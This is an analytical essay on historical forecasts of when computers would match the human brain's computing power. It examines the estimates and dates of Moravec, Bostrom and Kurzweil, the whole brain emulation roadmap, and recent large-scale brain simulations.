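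It also depends on using an ordinary computer as the standard. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors ran at only about 1,000 MIPS, and its special chips did the rest of the computing. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the exchange, guessed that reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the same chess ability for less than $6,000. Moravec accepted that special hardware sometimes helps but thought its advantage could be short-lived, since ordinary processors soon catch up. If he was wrong about that, affordable machines could reach a given estimate of the brain's computing power well before the date projected from the trend for ordinary computers.

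### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many AI researchers dismissed dates like Moravec's because their field had advanced so slowly. He answered that the computing power available to a typical AI program had stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, while general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold.

The reason was money. In the 1950s the few AI laboratories used some of the largest computers. Then early promises failed, military support declined, and more researchers had to share the funds, so they bought cheaper machines. As the price of computing fell, they could get the same speed for less money. Moravec's paper and his chapter summary, *Power and Presence* (1998), give the following examples.

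| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

By 1990 computers were cheap enough that further progress in chips went into speed. The power available to an individual program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years computers began to read printed text and recognise speech reliably, and robot vehicles drove across the country. Chess programs were the main exception to the long standstill. They had improved steadily throughout because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

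The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, funders could have sped it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best machine any AI researcher has, Moravec needed to show that nobody had one much faster than 1 MIPS. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer, before 1990.

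In 1992 Moravec adapted a robot-mapping program in half a dozen ways to run on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from it, because the processors spent so long exchanging data, while his desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS. He also pointed out that there were few supercomputers and that weapons laboratories and codebreakers had most of them. This is fairly convincing evidence that AI researchers had little computing speed available, but it doesn't show that the lack of speed held them back. Hanson noted that Moravec's examples came from fields already known for needing fast computers.

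### Working out the date

A program with 500 MIPS in 1998 needed 200,000 times more to reach 100 million MIPS. That is 17.6 doublings, which gives these dates for different doubling times:

- at 12 months, about 2016
- at 18 months, about 2024
- at 24 months, about 2033

Moravec believed that computers had doubled in power every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He saw no sign of a slowdown and thought the pace might quicken. He could have forecast 2016 on those premises, but he wrote that cheap machines would reach his estimate of the brain's computing power in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030.

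The extra years may have come from his expectations about chips. He expected existing techniques to last another decade and to produce chips of over 100,000 MIPS by the end of it. Going from 500 to 100,000 MIPS in ten years takes 7.6 doublings, or one every 16 months, which is slower than the rate he gave for the late 1990s. The last factor of 1,000 takes ten more doublings, which would end in 2018 at 12 months each, 2023 at 18 and 2028 at 24. His forecast of the "2020s" therefore left some room for progress to slow, whether or not he intended this.

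Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing power much sooner. The largest of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and he thought their successors would be more than fast enough within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that much to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the computer. When a commenter, David Villa, objected that proving it possible would be worth $20 million, Moravec replied that it would really cost hundreds of millions and that too few people believed in the project.

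This choice of machine explains most of the movement in his dates since the 1970s.

| Forecast made | Brain estimate, operations/s | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | in about 10 years |
| 1976 | about 10^12 | a set of processors for $1 million | in 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | in about 20 years |
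| 1988 | 10^13 | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | a $1,000 computer | the 2020s |

Between 1974 and 1988, Moravec's forecast date moved about forty years later. The tenfold rise in his brain estimate accounts for only 3.3 doublings of computing power per dollar. Cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $10,000, a factor of several hundred thousand, adds about 18 doublings, or 27 to 36 years at one every 18 to 24 months. Moravec had stopped expecting a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings and was waiting for computers that an ordinary laboratory could buy.

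Later writers have not always distinguished Moravec's forecast for supercomputers from his forecast for $10,000 machines. A wiki page, *Hans Moravec*, repeats a claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that Moravec in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010, though by Moravec's own account he predicted 2020 or 2030. Both dates could come from the same forecast, because a $10 million supercomputer would be about a thousand times as fast as a $10,000 machine and so would reach the brain estimate ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years, earlier.

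In 1998 Moravec multiplied his brain estimate by ten again and divided the price by ten. Together these changes add 6.6 doublings, which at 18 months each would have delayed the forecast date by another ten years. The date hardly moved, because the cost of computing was falling faster in his newer data than before.

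## The forecasts of the late 1990s for 2015 to 2020

Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in the 2020s. The best-known dates between 2015 and 2020 came from Bostrom and Kurzweil, who wrote at about the same time. Bostrom forecast when the world's fastest supercomputer would match the brain, while Kurzweil was mainly interested in a computer that an ordinary person could buy. They also used different estimates of the brain's computation, but some of their dates fell within five years of each other.

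### Bostrom's upper and lower estimates

Bostrom got his upper estimate by synapse counting:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

He rounded the result down to 10^17 operations a second and counted each bit as one operation without saying why. For the same number of spikes, his total is 320 times what Freitas would have got after dividing by 64, a difference of more than eight doublings.

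Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher than this but might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so a computer might do the work of a group without copying every neuron in it. His figure of 100 signals a second was also high, and with an average of one a second the same calculation gives 2.5 × 10^15.

He considered a higher estimate because whether a neuron fires can depend on exactly when its inputs arrive. A simulation that tracked time in thousandths of a second, rather than the hundredths that 100 Hz implies, would need ten times as many operations. He did not raise the estimate because he suspected that his other figures were too high.

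Bostrom took his lower estimate, 10^14, from Moravec. It assumes efficient programs that each do the job of about a thousand neurons, and Bostrom acknowledged that neuroscientists didn't yet know enough about the cortex for anyone to write them.

He also noted that engineers might be able to find these shortcuts only by studying a complete simulated brain. They would then have to build one without the shortcuts first, and the more efficient version would come too late to be the first human-level AI. In that case the forecast should use the upper estimate, with its later dates.

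### From the estimates to the years

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. He predicted that supercomputers would reach the lower estimate of the brain's computation, 10^14 operations a second, between 2004 and 2008. That takes 6.1 doublings, which would end in early 2004 or early 2007, so 2008 is about a year later than his assumptions imply.

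He gave 2015 and 2024 for the upper estimate. Those dates match the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17, which takes 17.3 doublings to reach. Reaching the rounded figure of 10^17 takes 16 doublings, which would end around the start of 2014 or 2022. He probably worked out the dates before rounding the brain estimate.

Bostrom allowed an extra decade for AI researchers to get equally fast machines. With that delay, the date could be as late as 2014 to 2018 under the lower estimate and 2025 to 2034 under the upper one.

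Both upper dates fall after 2012, the point beyond which he no longer relied on Moore's law. He expected chipmakers to reach the limits of existing silicon technology in about 2007, and he listed ways they might continue:

- drawing finer circuits with X-rays or beams of electrons
- stacking several layers of circuits on one chip
- using other materials, such as gallium arsenide
- connecting large numbers of moderately fast processors, which suits brain simulation because so much of the work can happen at once

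Companies were already developing these techniques, and the industry was spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year on chip research. Bostrom noted that this funding would level off sooner or later, which could slow progress.

He did not expect a fast enough computer to be intelligent by itself. He made "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to imitate them. He chose such an early date mainly because of evidence that the cortex starts out fairly uniform and gets much of its structure from experience. In newborn ferrets, for example, researchers had replaced the auditory cortex's normal input with input from the eyes, and that region became sensitive to visual features. If the human cortex develops in the same way, a programmer would need a few learning rules and a rough initial layout, and could leave the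 rest to training.

### An earlier date from a slower doubling time

Bostrom updated the paper several times. In October 1998 he added that the US Department of Energy had ordered an $85 million machine that would perform 10^13 operations a second, for delivery in 2000. That was on schedule or slightly ahead. In August 2000 he reported that IBM was working on Blue Gene, a supercomputer that was supposed to exceed 10^15 operations a second in about 2005. Reaching that speed from the 1997 record would require doubling every nine or ten months, faster than either of the rates he had used.

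This planned machine strongly influenced his next forecast. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) gave the same range of brain estimates in different units, from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS. He assumed a doubling time of two years, which he called conservative, and wrote that supercomputers would reach the top of the range before 2019.

His date works only if the starting point is Blue Gene, which was planned to reach 10^15 operations a second in 2005. Getting from there to 10^17 takes 6.6 doublings, which leads to 2018. The fastest computers when he wrote performed about 10^13 operations a second, and reaching 10^17 from there takes 13.3 doublings, or 27 years, which leads to about 2027.

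Bostrom had assumed slower growth than in 1998, but he also counted on a hundredfold jump in the next five years. According to his postscript of October 2005, the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's 10^14 but had only about a quarter of the speed planned for Blue Gene. If speed doubles every two years, that shortfall alone adds four years to the forecast.

Bostrom added that the exact numbers didn't matter much, because computers would almost certainly match the brain's power well before 2050. This claim is much safer, because supercomputers would reach 10^17 in 2046 even if their speed doubled only once every three years from the 1997 record.

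### Kurzweil's $1,000 computer

Kurzweil was an inventor whose companies had made reading machines for blind people and speech-recognition software. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready, even when they can get their invention to work. He started studying technology trends to time his own projects better.

In a 1999 book he estimated the brain's computation as follows:

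10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

A calculation here is one connection between neurons processing one signal. Kurzweil derived his figure of 200 calculations a second per connection from the time a neuron takes to reset after firing, about five milliseconds, so it is the maximum rate, not the average. If each connection instead averages one calculation a second, the total is 10^14 calculations a second, which is Moravec's figure. Kurzweil called his estimate "conservatively high" and noted that others were ten to a thousand times lower.

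To get a date, he started with chips designed to run neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units that pass weighted signals to one another. In 1997, $2,000 bought chips that could perform 2 × 10^9 connection calculations a second. He expected this number to double every 12 months, because the number of processors on a chip and the speed of each one were both doubling every two years, quadrupling the total in that time. By 2020, after 23 doublings, $2,000 would buy about 1.7 × 10^16 calculations a second.

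This argument holds only if both trends continue. If chips had kept gaining processors but stopped getting faster, the total would have doubled only every two years, and 23 doublings would have taken until 2043.

Kurzweil estimated that an ordinary $1,000 personal computer would not match the brain until 2025, because general-purpose calculations cost more than the simple, repetitive ones in a neural network. He also calculated that $1,000 would not buy enough memory to match the brain until 2023. He still settled on "around the year 2020" for a $1,000 computer, because he thought that most computing would be of the neural-network kind by then and that programmers could make up for a shortage of memory with extra speed. He estimated that supercomputers were 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as personal computers, so they would match the brain around 2010.

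Two years later he changed the growth curve. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Their speed had doubled every three years before 1950 and about once a year in the 1990s. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing, and matched the data with this formula:

log10(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

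The left side is the base-10 logarithm of the number of calculations, which is 16.3 for Kurzweil's brain estimate of 2 × 10^16. The formula reaches that value in late 2023, so he listed 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy the capacity of a human brain. But later in the same essay he wrote that personal computers would match the brain "by around 2020", when the formula gives a little over 10^15, about 6 per cent of his estimate.

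Kurzweil also assumed special hardware to reach the 2023 date. From 2000 onwards, he counted neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's. For ordinary calculations at 100 times the cost, the same formula gives late 2029.

### The figures of 2005

In a second book, published in 2005, Kurzweil lowered his brain estimate to 10^16 and argued for it in a different way. He now used the functional method on three parts of the nervous system:

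- **Retina.** He repeated Moravec's calculation, scaling up by weight, and got about 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.
- **Hearing.** The researcher Lloyd Watts estimated that a program needs about 10^11 calculations a second to locate sounds as well as a person does. The brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of its neurons, so scaling up by neurons gives no more than about 10^14.
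- **Cerebellum.** A simulation of 10,000 neurons from this region, which is important for learned skills, took about 10^8 calculations a second. That is 10,000 per neuron, or 10^15 for the whole brain.

Kurzweil thought the similar results supported one another, but he had scaled the retina by weight and the other two by number of neurons. Scaling the retina by neurons as well gives 10^12, and the three results then differ by a factor of a thousand. He did leave some margin by choosing 10^16, ten times the highest of them.

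He gave a separate figure for copying a particular person's memories and personality into a computer. This might require simulating individual neurons and their parts, at about 1,000 calculations for every signal that crosses a synapse:

10^16 signals per second × 1,000 calculations per signal = 10^19 calculations per second

Kurzweil expected this kind of copying to be possible by 2040. He estimated that computing power grows a thousandfold in about eight years, so hardware explains only part of the delay after 2020. Copying would also require a way to scan a living or preserved brain in enough detail.

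His growth curve reached the basic 10^16 for $1,000 in 2025. He brought this date forward to "around 2020" by adding two kinds of savings. Chips designed for a particular task could be a thousand times more cost-effective on repetitive work, and users could borrow computing power over the internet, where he believed at least 99 per cent of capacity was idle.

Borrowing idle computer time is a weak reason to expect an earlier date. It might give some users far more power than they had paid for, but a simulated brain that ran all day would keep its owner's computer busy, so if everyone ran one, there would be no idle time left to borrow. The special chips are a better reason, if most of the brain's work is repetitive enough for them.

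In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil gave the same figure of 10^16 and the same date, but said they followed from the semiconductor industry's own projections. This is hard to reconcile with his other statements. In a published talk, he said conventional chips would provide 10^14 calculations a second for $1,000 by 2018 or 2019 if they followed the industry's roadmap, which is a hundred times less than 10^16.

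The forecast date stayed the same despite these changes in the reasoning. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil again expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020, but his brain estimate was back to 2 × 10^16. He wrote that this figure came from simulations of brain regions, but those simulations had given him 10^14 to 10^15. He had calculated 2 × 10^16 from connections in 1999.

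### Two kinds of machine in one window

The following table puts these forecasts beside Moravec's.

| Forecast | Brain estimate, operations/s | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |
| Bostrom, 2000 | 10^17 | fastest supercomputer | before 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | supercomputer | about 2010 |
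| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer, mostly for neural networks | about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | ordinary $1,000 computer | 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer for neural networks | about 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer | 2025, or about 2020 with special chips and borrowed power |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | the 2020s |

Bostrom's date of 2015 is for a supercomputer that meets his upper estimate of brain computation, while Kurzweil's date of 2020 is for a cheap computer that meets a lower estimate. Kurzweil's estimate is about a twelfth of Bostrom's unrounded 2.5 × 10^17, which makes his date 3.6 years earlier if speed doubles every 12 months. His cheaper machine is at least 1,000 times slower than a supercomputer, which makes his date about ten years later. Together, these differences put Kurzweil's date about six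 years after Bostrom's, close to the actual gap of five years.

The two forecasters disagree more when their forecasts are compared for the same machine. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain in about 2010, while Bostrom's upper estimate gives 2015 to 2024. If a $1,000 computer is 1,000 times slower than the best supercomputer, it would meet Bostrom's upper estimate between 2025 and 2039. Anyone who checks "the forecast for 2020" against real hardware therefore has to specify the forecaster and the machine.

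In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range that includes 2015 to 2020. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising such things within thirty years. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His range doesn't belong in the table because he was forecasting the intelligence itself rather than a computer with the brain's speed.

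Kurzweil also expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. He set the "singularity", a profound transformation of human life by machine intelligence, at 2045. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, concluded that the 2045 date was largely an extrapolation from hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. In its reconstruction, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, it would add at least 10^26 calculations a second of capacity each year.

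### Why the dates fell so close together

Bostrom's upper and lower estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but that is only ten doublings, or ten to fifteen years at his rates. The supercomputer dates in the table run from 2004 to 2024, and the dates for cheap computers all fall in the 2020s.

The forecasters also shared some of their evidence. Bostrom took his lower estimate from Moravec and used Moravec's graph of computing power to illustrate his later essay. Kurzweil had his own growth curve, but in 2005 he also relied on Moravec's retina calculation. Their similar dates therefore support one another less than if each forecaster had worked independently.

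Kurzweil saw the brain estimate's small effect on his forecast dates as a strength. He wrote that estimates higher or lower by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) would shift the dates by only a few years. In his 2005 book, he wrote that the singularity would come about 8 years later if his brain estimate was a thousand times too low, about 15 years later if it was a million times too low, and about 21 years later if it was a billion times too low.

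These delays are so short only because he expected growth to keep speeding up. At a steady doubling time of 18 months, the same errors would delay the date by 15, 30 and 45 years.

### Reception and hedges

Some early readers took the dates very seriously. The reviewer of the 1999 book in The Christian Science Monitor (*'Human' machines*) trusted Kurzweil because of his record with earlier predictions. But the review gave the brain's speed as "about 20 billion calculations per second", a millionth of Kurzweil's figure. By his numbers, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips would reach that speed by 2001, so the date for a $1,000 computer makes no sense with such a low brain estimate.

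Kurzweil had made one impressive forecast with a similar method. In his first book, he noted that the best chess computers were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human players were hardly improving, and he concluded that a computer would beat the world champion in 1998. Deep Blue did it in 1997. But chess ratings measure people and computers on the same scale, so he knew what level the computers had to reach. For the brain, he could project the growth of computing power but had only a rough guess at how much was needed.

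Critics were more sceptical of the assumptions behind the dates. The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed the 1999 book, argued that a computer only manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it, and that no amount of computation would make it conscious. His objection does not affect the hardware date, since a computer could match the brain's speed without being conscious.

Other critics, responding to the 2005 book, addressed the growth curve more directly. The physicist Paul Davies objected that exponential growth never lasts. Theodore Modis, who studies technological forecasting, argued that real growth usually follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil already accepted this of any single technology, and expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He believed another technology would take over, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, and he favoured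 three-dimensional chips. Earlier changes of technology gave him some reason to expect another, but no reason to expect that it would arrive on time.

In 1999 he wrote that he might be off by only "a year or two", although his dates for a $1,000 computer already ranged from 2020 to 2025 depending on the type of calculation. He was more careful about what the hardware would achieve. In Scientific American he called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, and he expected the software to take until about 2029.

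Bostrom was less certain of his conclusion. In March 2008 he added a note explaining that he had deliberately promised only "the case for" superhuman AI in the first third of the century, and that one could also make a case against it. All things considered, he thought there was less than a 50 per cent chance that anyone would develop superintelligence by 2033, though he did not withdraw his hardware dates. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is a far more demanding standard than a computer with the brain's speed.

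## Estimates from brain simulation, 2005 to 2026

Most of the estimates behind the forecasts of the 1990s were based on only a few operations for each spike at a synapse. Detailed simulations of neurons use far more, because they divide each cell into short sections and recalculate the voltage and currents in every section thousands of times per simulated second. Scaling such a simulation up to a whole brain gives figures far above Moravec's or Bostrom's, and so much later dates. But these figures estimate the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts, which may be very different from the computation needed to match its abilities.

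### Scaling up from ten thousand neurons

In 2005 IBM and the Swiss university EPFL launched the Blue Brain project, which aimed to build a software replica of a neocortical column, a small block of tissue from a rat's cortex. The column would have 10,000 neurons with realistic branches and working ion channels, joined by 10 million to 100 million synapses. The researchers intended to run it in real time on a computer that performed 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is about 2.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s for each neuron, so for a whole brain:

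2.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s

Bostrom did this calculation in his postscript of October 2005 and got about 2 × 10^19, which he described as a hundred times his own estimate for simulating neurons individually. His result implies 10^10 neurons, although he assumed 10^11 in the paper. He wrote that he was scaling to the entire brain, but 10^10 would be a fair rounding for the neocortex alone, which has about 16 billion neurons. With 10^11 neurons, the result is more than two thousand times his earlier estimate, a difference of 11 doublings. At the growth rates he assumed in 1998, supercomputers would take another 11 to 17 years to make up that difference.

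When Merkle estimated the brain's computation by counting synapses, he allowed ten operations a second for each one. Blue Brain's computer had between 230,000 and 2.3 million FLOP/s available per synapse, most of it for computing what happens inside the cells.

The figure of 22.8 × 10^12 was the speed of the computer. When Bostrom wrote, nobody had shown that simulating the column needed all of that speed, or that the simulation would run in real time. He thought success would provide "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power needed for human intelligence. It could provide at most an upper bound, and only if a full-sized version behaved like a brain, which a simulation of 10,000 neurons can't show.

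Carlsmith's review includes two later estimates from similar work. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, a group at IBM, calculated in 2009 that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led Blue Brain, gave 10^18 FLOP/s for a detailed model and 4 × 10^29 for one that included molecules. His lower figure is about 1/200 of what you get by scaling his own project's computer to 10^11 neurons, which suggests that even one researcher can use "a detailed simulation" to mean very different amounts of computation.

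### What each level of detail costs

The fullest attempt to set out the options is Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished this from a simulation that reproduces only a system's outward results, because an emulation also reproduces the internal steps that lead to them, at some chosen level of detail.

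They described eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. For eight of them, they estimated the computing power required by multiplying the number of items by the FLOPs needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. They also estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power, using first the trend for supercomputers and then the slower trend for retail computers.

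| Level | What the program keeps track of | Items × FLOPs × updates per second | FLOP/s as listed | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, retail trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 × 1 × 10^2 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | spikes of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | also ion channels, currents and voltages in each compartment | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
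| 6 | also concentrations of the cell's small molecules | 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | also proteins and gene activity | 10^19 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | also the states of protein complexes | 10^20 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | also where those complexes are in the cell | 10^21 × 10^3 × 10^6 | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | single molecules | 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

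The first two levels represent the brain as a set of modules or connected regions, and the last includes quantum effects. Sandberg and Bostrom put question marks instead of computing requirements for these three levels.

Carlsmith remarked that the entry for level 4, the network of spiking neurons, looks inconsistent with the table's own method. Its three factors multiply to 10^19, ten times the listed figure. The discrepancy at level 5 is larger. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom listed a very similar model, with 10^15 compartments at 1,200 FLOPs each, and estimated that it would need 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That total leaves out how many times a second the program has to update each compartment, so the table's level 5 figure is more than 8,000 times higher.

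Markram's 4 × 10^29 for a molecular model falls between levels 8 and 9. It is more than ten trillion times smaller than the roadmap's figure for tracking single molecules, so he presumably meant a much less detailed model.

### Which level would be enough?

Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, which means that one can predict a system's large-scale behaviour without following everything at the small scale. A computer has it, because someone can imitate its logic operations exactly without simulating the electric currents that carry them out, but a turbulent fluid lacks it, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. If the brain has scale separation at the synapse, for example, a simple rule for how each synapse responds could replace the chemistry underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain has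 no scale separation above the atomic scale.

In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models. Another two thought the first emulations might need levels 8 or 9, after which researchers could learn to run most of the brain at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or something more detailed to include everything that ion channels, chemical signals and changes in proteins contribute.

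That consensus still spans computing requirements from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a range of 23 doublings. It also came from a poll of people interested enough in brain emulation to attend a workshop on it. Their answers were about copying a particular brain, which is a stricter goal than building a machine that can do a person's work.

### The roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom gave a date for each level of simulation because the required level was unknown. They estimated that computing power per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for retail machines. With the same brain estimate and budget, the date for a spiking network is 2019 on the supercomputer trend and 2042 on the retail trend.

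The supercomputer dates are also too early for $1 million. They start from 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, the speed of Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that cost about $100 million. By the roadmap's own formula, $1 million bought only about 10^13 FLOP/s of supercomputing that year. Correcting for this factor of 100 adds 7.4 years to every supercomputer date, which moves level 4 from 2019 to 2026 and level 5 from 2033 to 2041. Using 10^19 FLOP/s for level 4, as its factors imply, moves it again to 2030. The retail dates start from the right place, but using 10^19 FLOP/s moves level 4 from 2042 to 2049.

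Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that raising a project's budget to $1 billion would bring each level forward by about 11 years on the supercomputer trend and 19 years on the retail one. They concluded that if level 5 was detailed enough, full human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. On the retail trend, only the billion-dollar project would reach level 5 by then, in 2049.

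Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) replaced the separate dates with many randomly generated futures, which varied in the level of detail required, the budget, and the rates of progress in scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance that emulation would arrive before 2064, provided it is feasible. It came early mostly in futures where a less detailed model was enough, while in later ones computing power was more likely to cause the delay. The model therefore largely carries over the workshop's uncertainty about how much detail is needed.

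### Computation in place of understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that a less detailed model of the brain needs much less computing power but much more understanding. Someone who knows what a brain region does can write a program that does the same thing. Someone who doesn't know can still simulate the region's parts, using the known rules for how each part behaves, and let the region's behaviour emerge. The second approach needs far more computing power, partly because the programmer doesn't know what the region does.

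The computation needed to simulate a brain can therefore fall without any change in the brain or its abilities. If neuroscientists discovered that a simple rule could replace most of the chemistry in a neuron, the computation needed might drop from 10^25 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom expected later emulations to need less detail than the first, much as Bostrom had in 1998.

One of their smaller calculations shows that the computing power a simulation needs may have little to do with intelligence. To estimate the computation needed to simulate a body for an emulated brain, they started from a detailed model of 30 arm muscles, which took a processor 240 seconds for each frame of animation. Scaling up to the body's roughly 600 muscles gave a figure on the order of 10^14 FLOP/s, the same amount Moravec had estimated for the whole human brain. Simulating muscles takes so much computation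 because soft tissue bends and presses together in complicated ways.

A figure of 10^22 FLOP/s for level 5 may be a good estimate of the computation needed to calculate the voltages throughout a human brain. That would be enough to match the brain's abilities if nothing important happens below that level. But like the brick count in Carlsmith's bridge example, the figure doesn't show the minimum needed.

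Not every simulation can safely be treated as an upper bound, because a model that omits a process the brain's abilities depend on could give too low an estimate of the computation needed. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that most models still leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

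### Simulations at the scale of a brain

Researchers have since run models with nearly as many neurons as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two of these models in the newest review. A third project has simulated a mouse's cortex in much greater detail.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 seconds |
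| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 158,976 nodes | about 32 seconds |

Both human-scale models use a simplified neuron that adds up incoming signals, gradually leaks the total away, and produces a spike when the total reaches a threshold. This puts them close to level 4. The cerebellum model, from a Japanese group led by Tadashi Yamazaki, reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. During the reflex, its main output cells fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range of 20 to 100 recorded in animals.

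The Digital Twin Brain simulates the whole brain. Its developers set the density of neurons in each region from brain scans, used other scans to estimate how strongly regions connect, and adjusted the model until its activity resembled a volunteer's. Across the cortex, the correlation between simulated and real scan signals was 0.75. The developers also used the model to predict how people would rate emotional images, with a correlation of 0.655 between predicted and actual ratings.

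These are achievements in computing, but they are weak evidence that the models work as brains do. A scan signal averages over many neurons, and the developers had fitted the model to such signals. No one has mapped a human brain synapse by synapse, so both groups assigned individual connections at random, following statistical rules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such work as feasibility studies, which mainly test whether existing computers can handle a network of that size.

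The mouse simulation, by contrast, had about ten thousand times fewer neurons and modeled each in much more detail. A release from Japan's University of Electro-Communications, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025), describes a model with 86 connected regions that follows electrical signals along the branches of each neuron. Yamazaki's group built it with the Allen Institute in Seattle, which supplied data on the cells and their connections. The website of the simulation software, Neulite, specifies a "perisomatic" model, which puts the active ion channels around the cell body and treats the branches as passive cables, so even this model simplifies most of the neuron. A film in the Allen Institute's release of the same title shows the simulated cortex at rest.

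According to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), each second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. Fugaku can perform more than 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so a machine that kept up with the mouse in the same way would need a rated speed of

4 × 10^17 × 32 ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second

This figure, for a resting mouse, is about 130 times Bostrom's upper estimate for an entire human brain, so the amount of computation a simulation uses does not measure ability.

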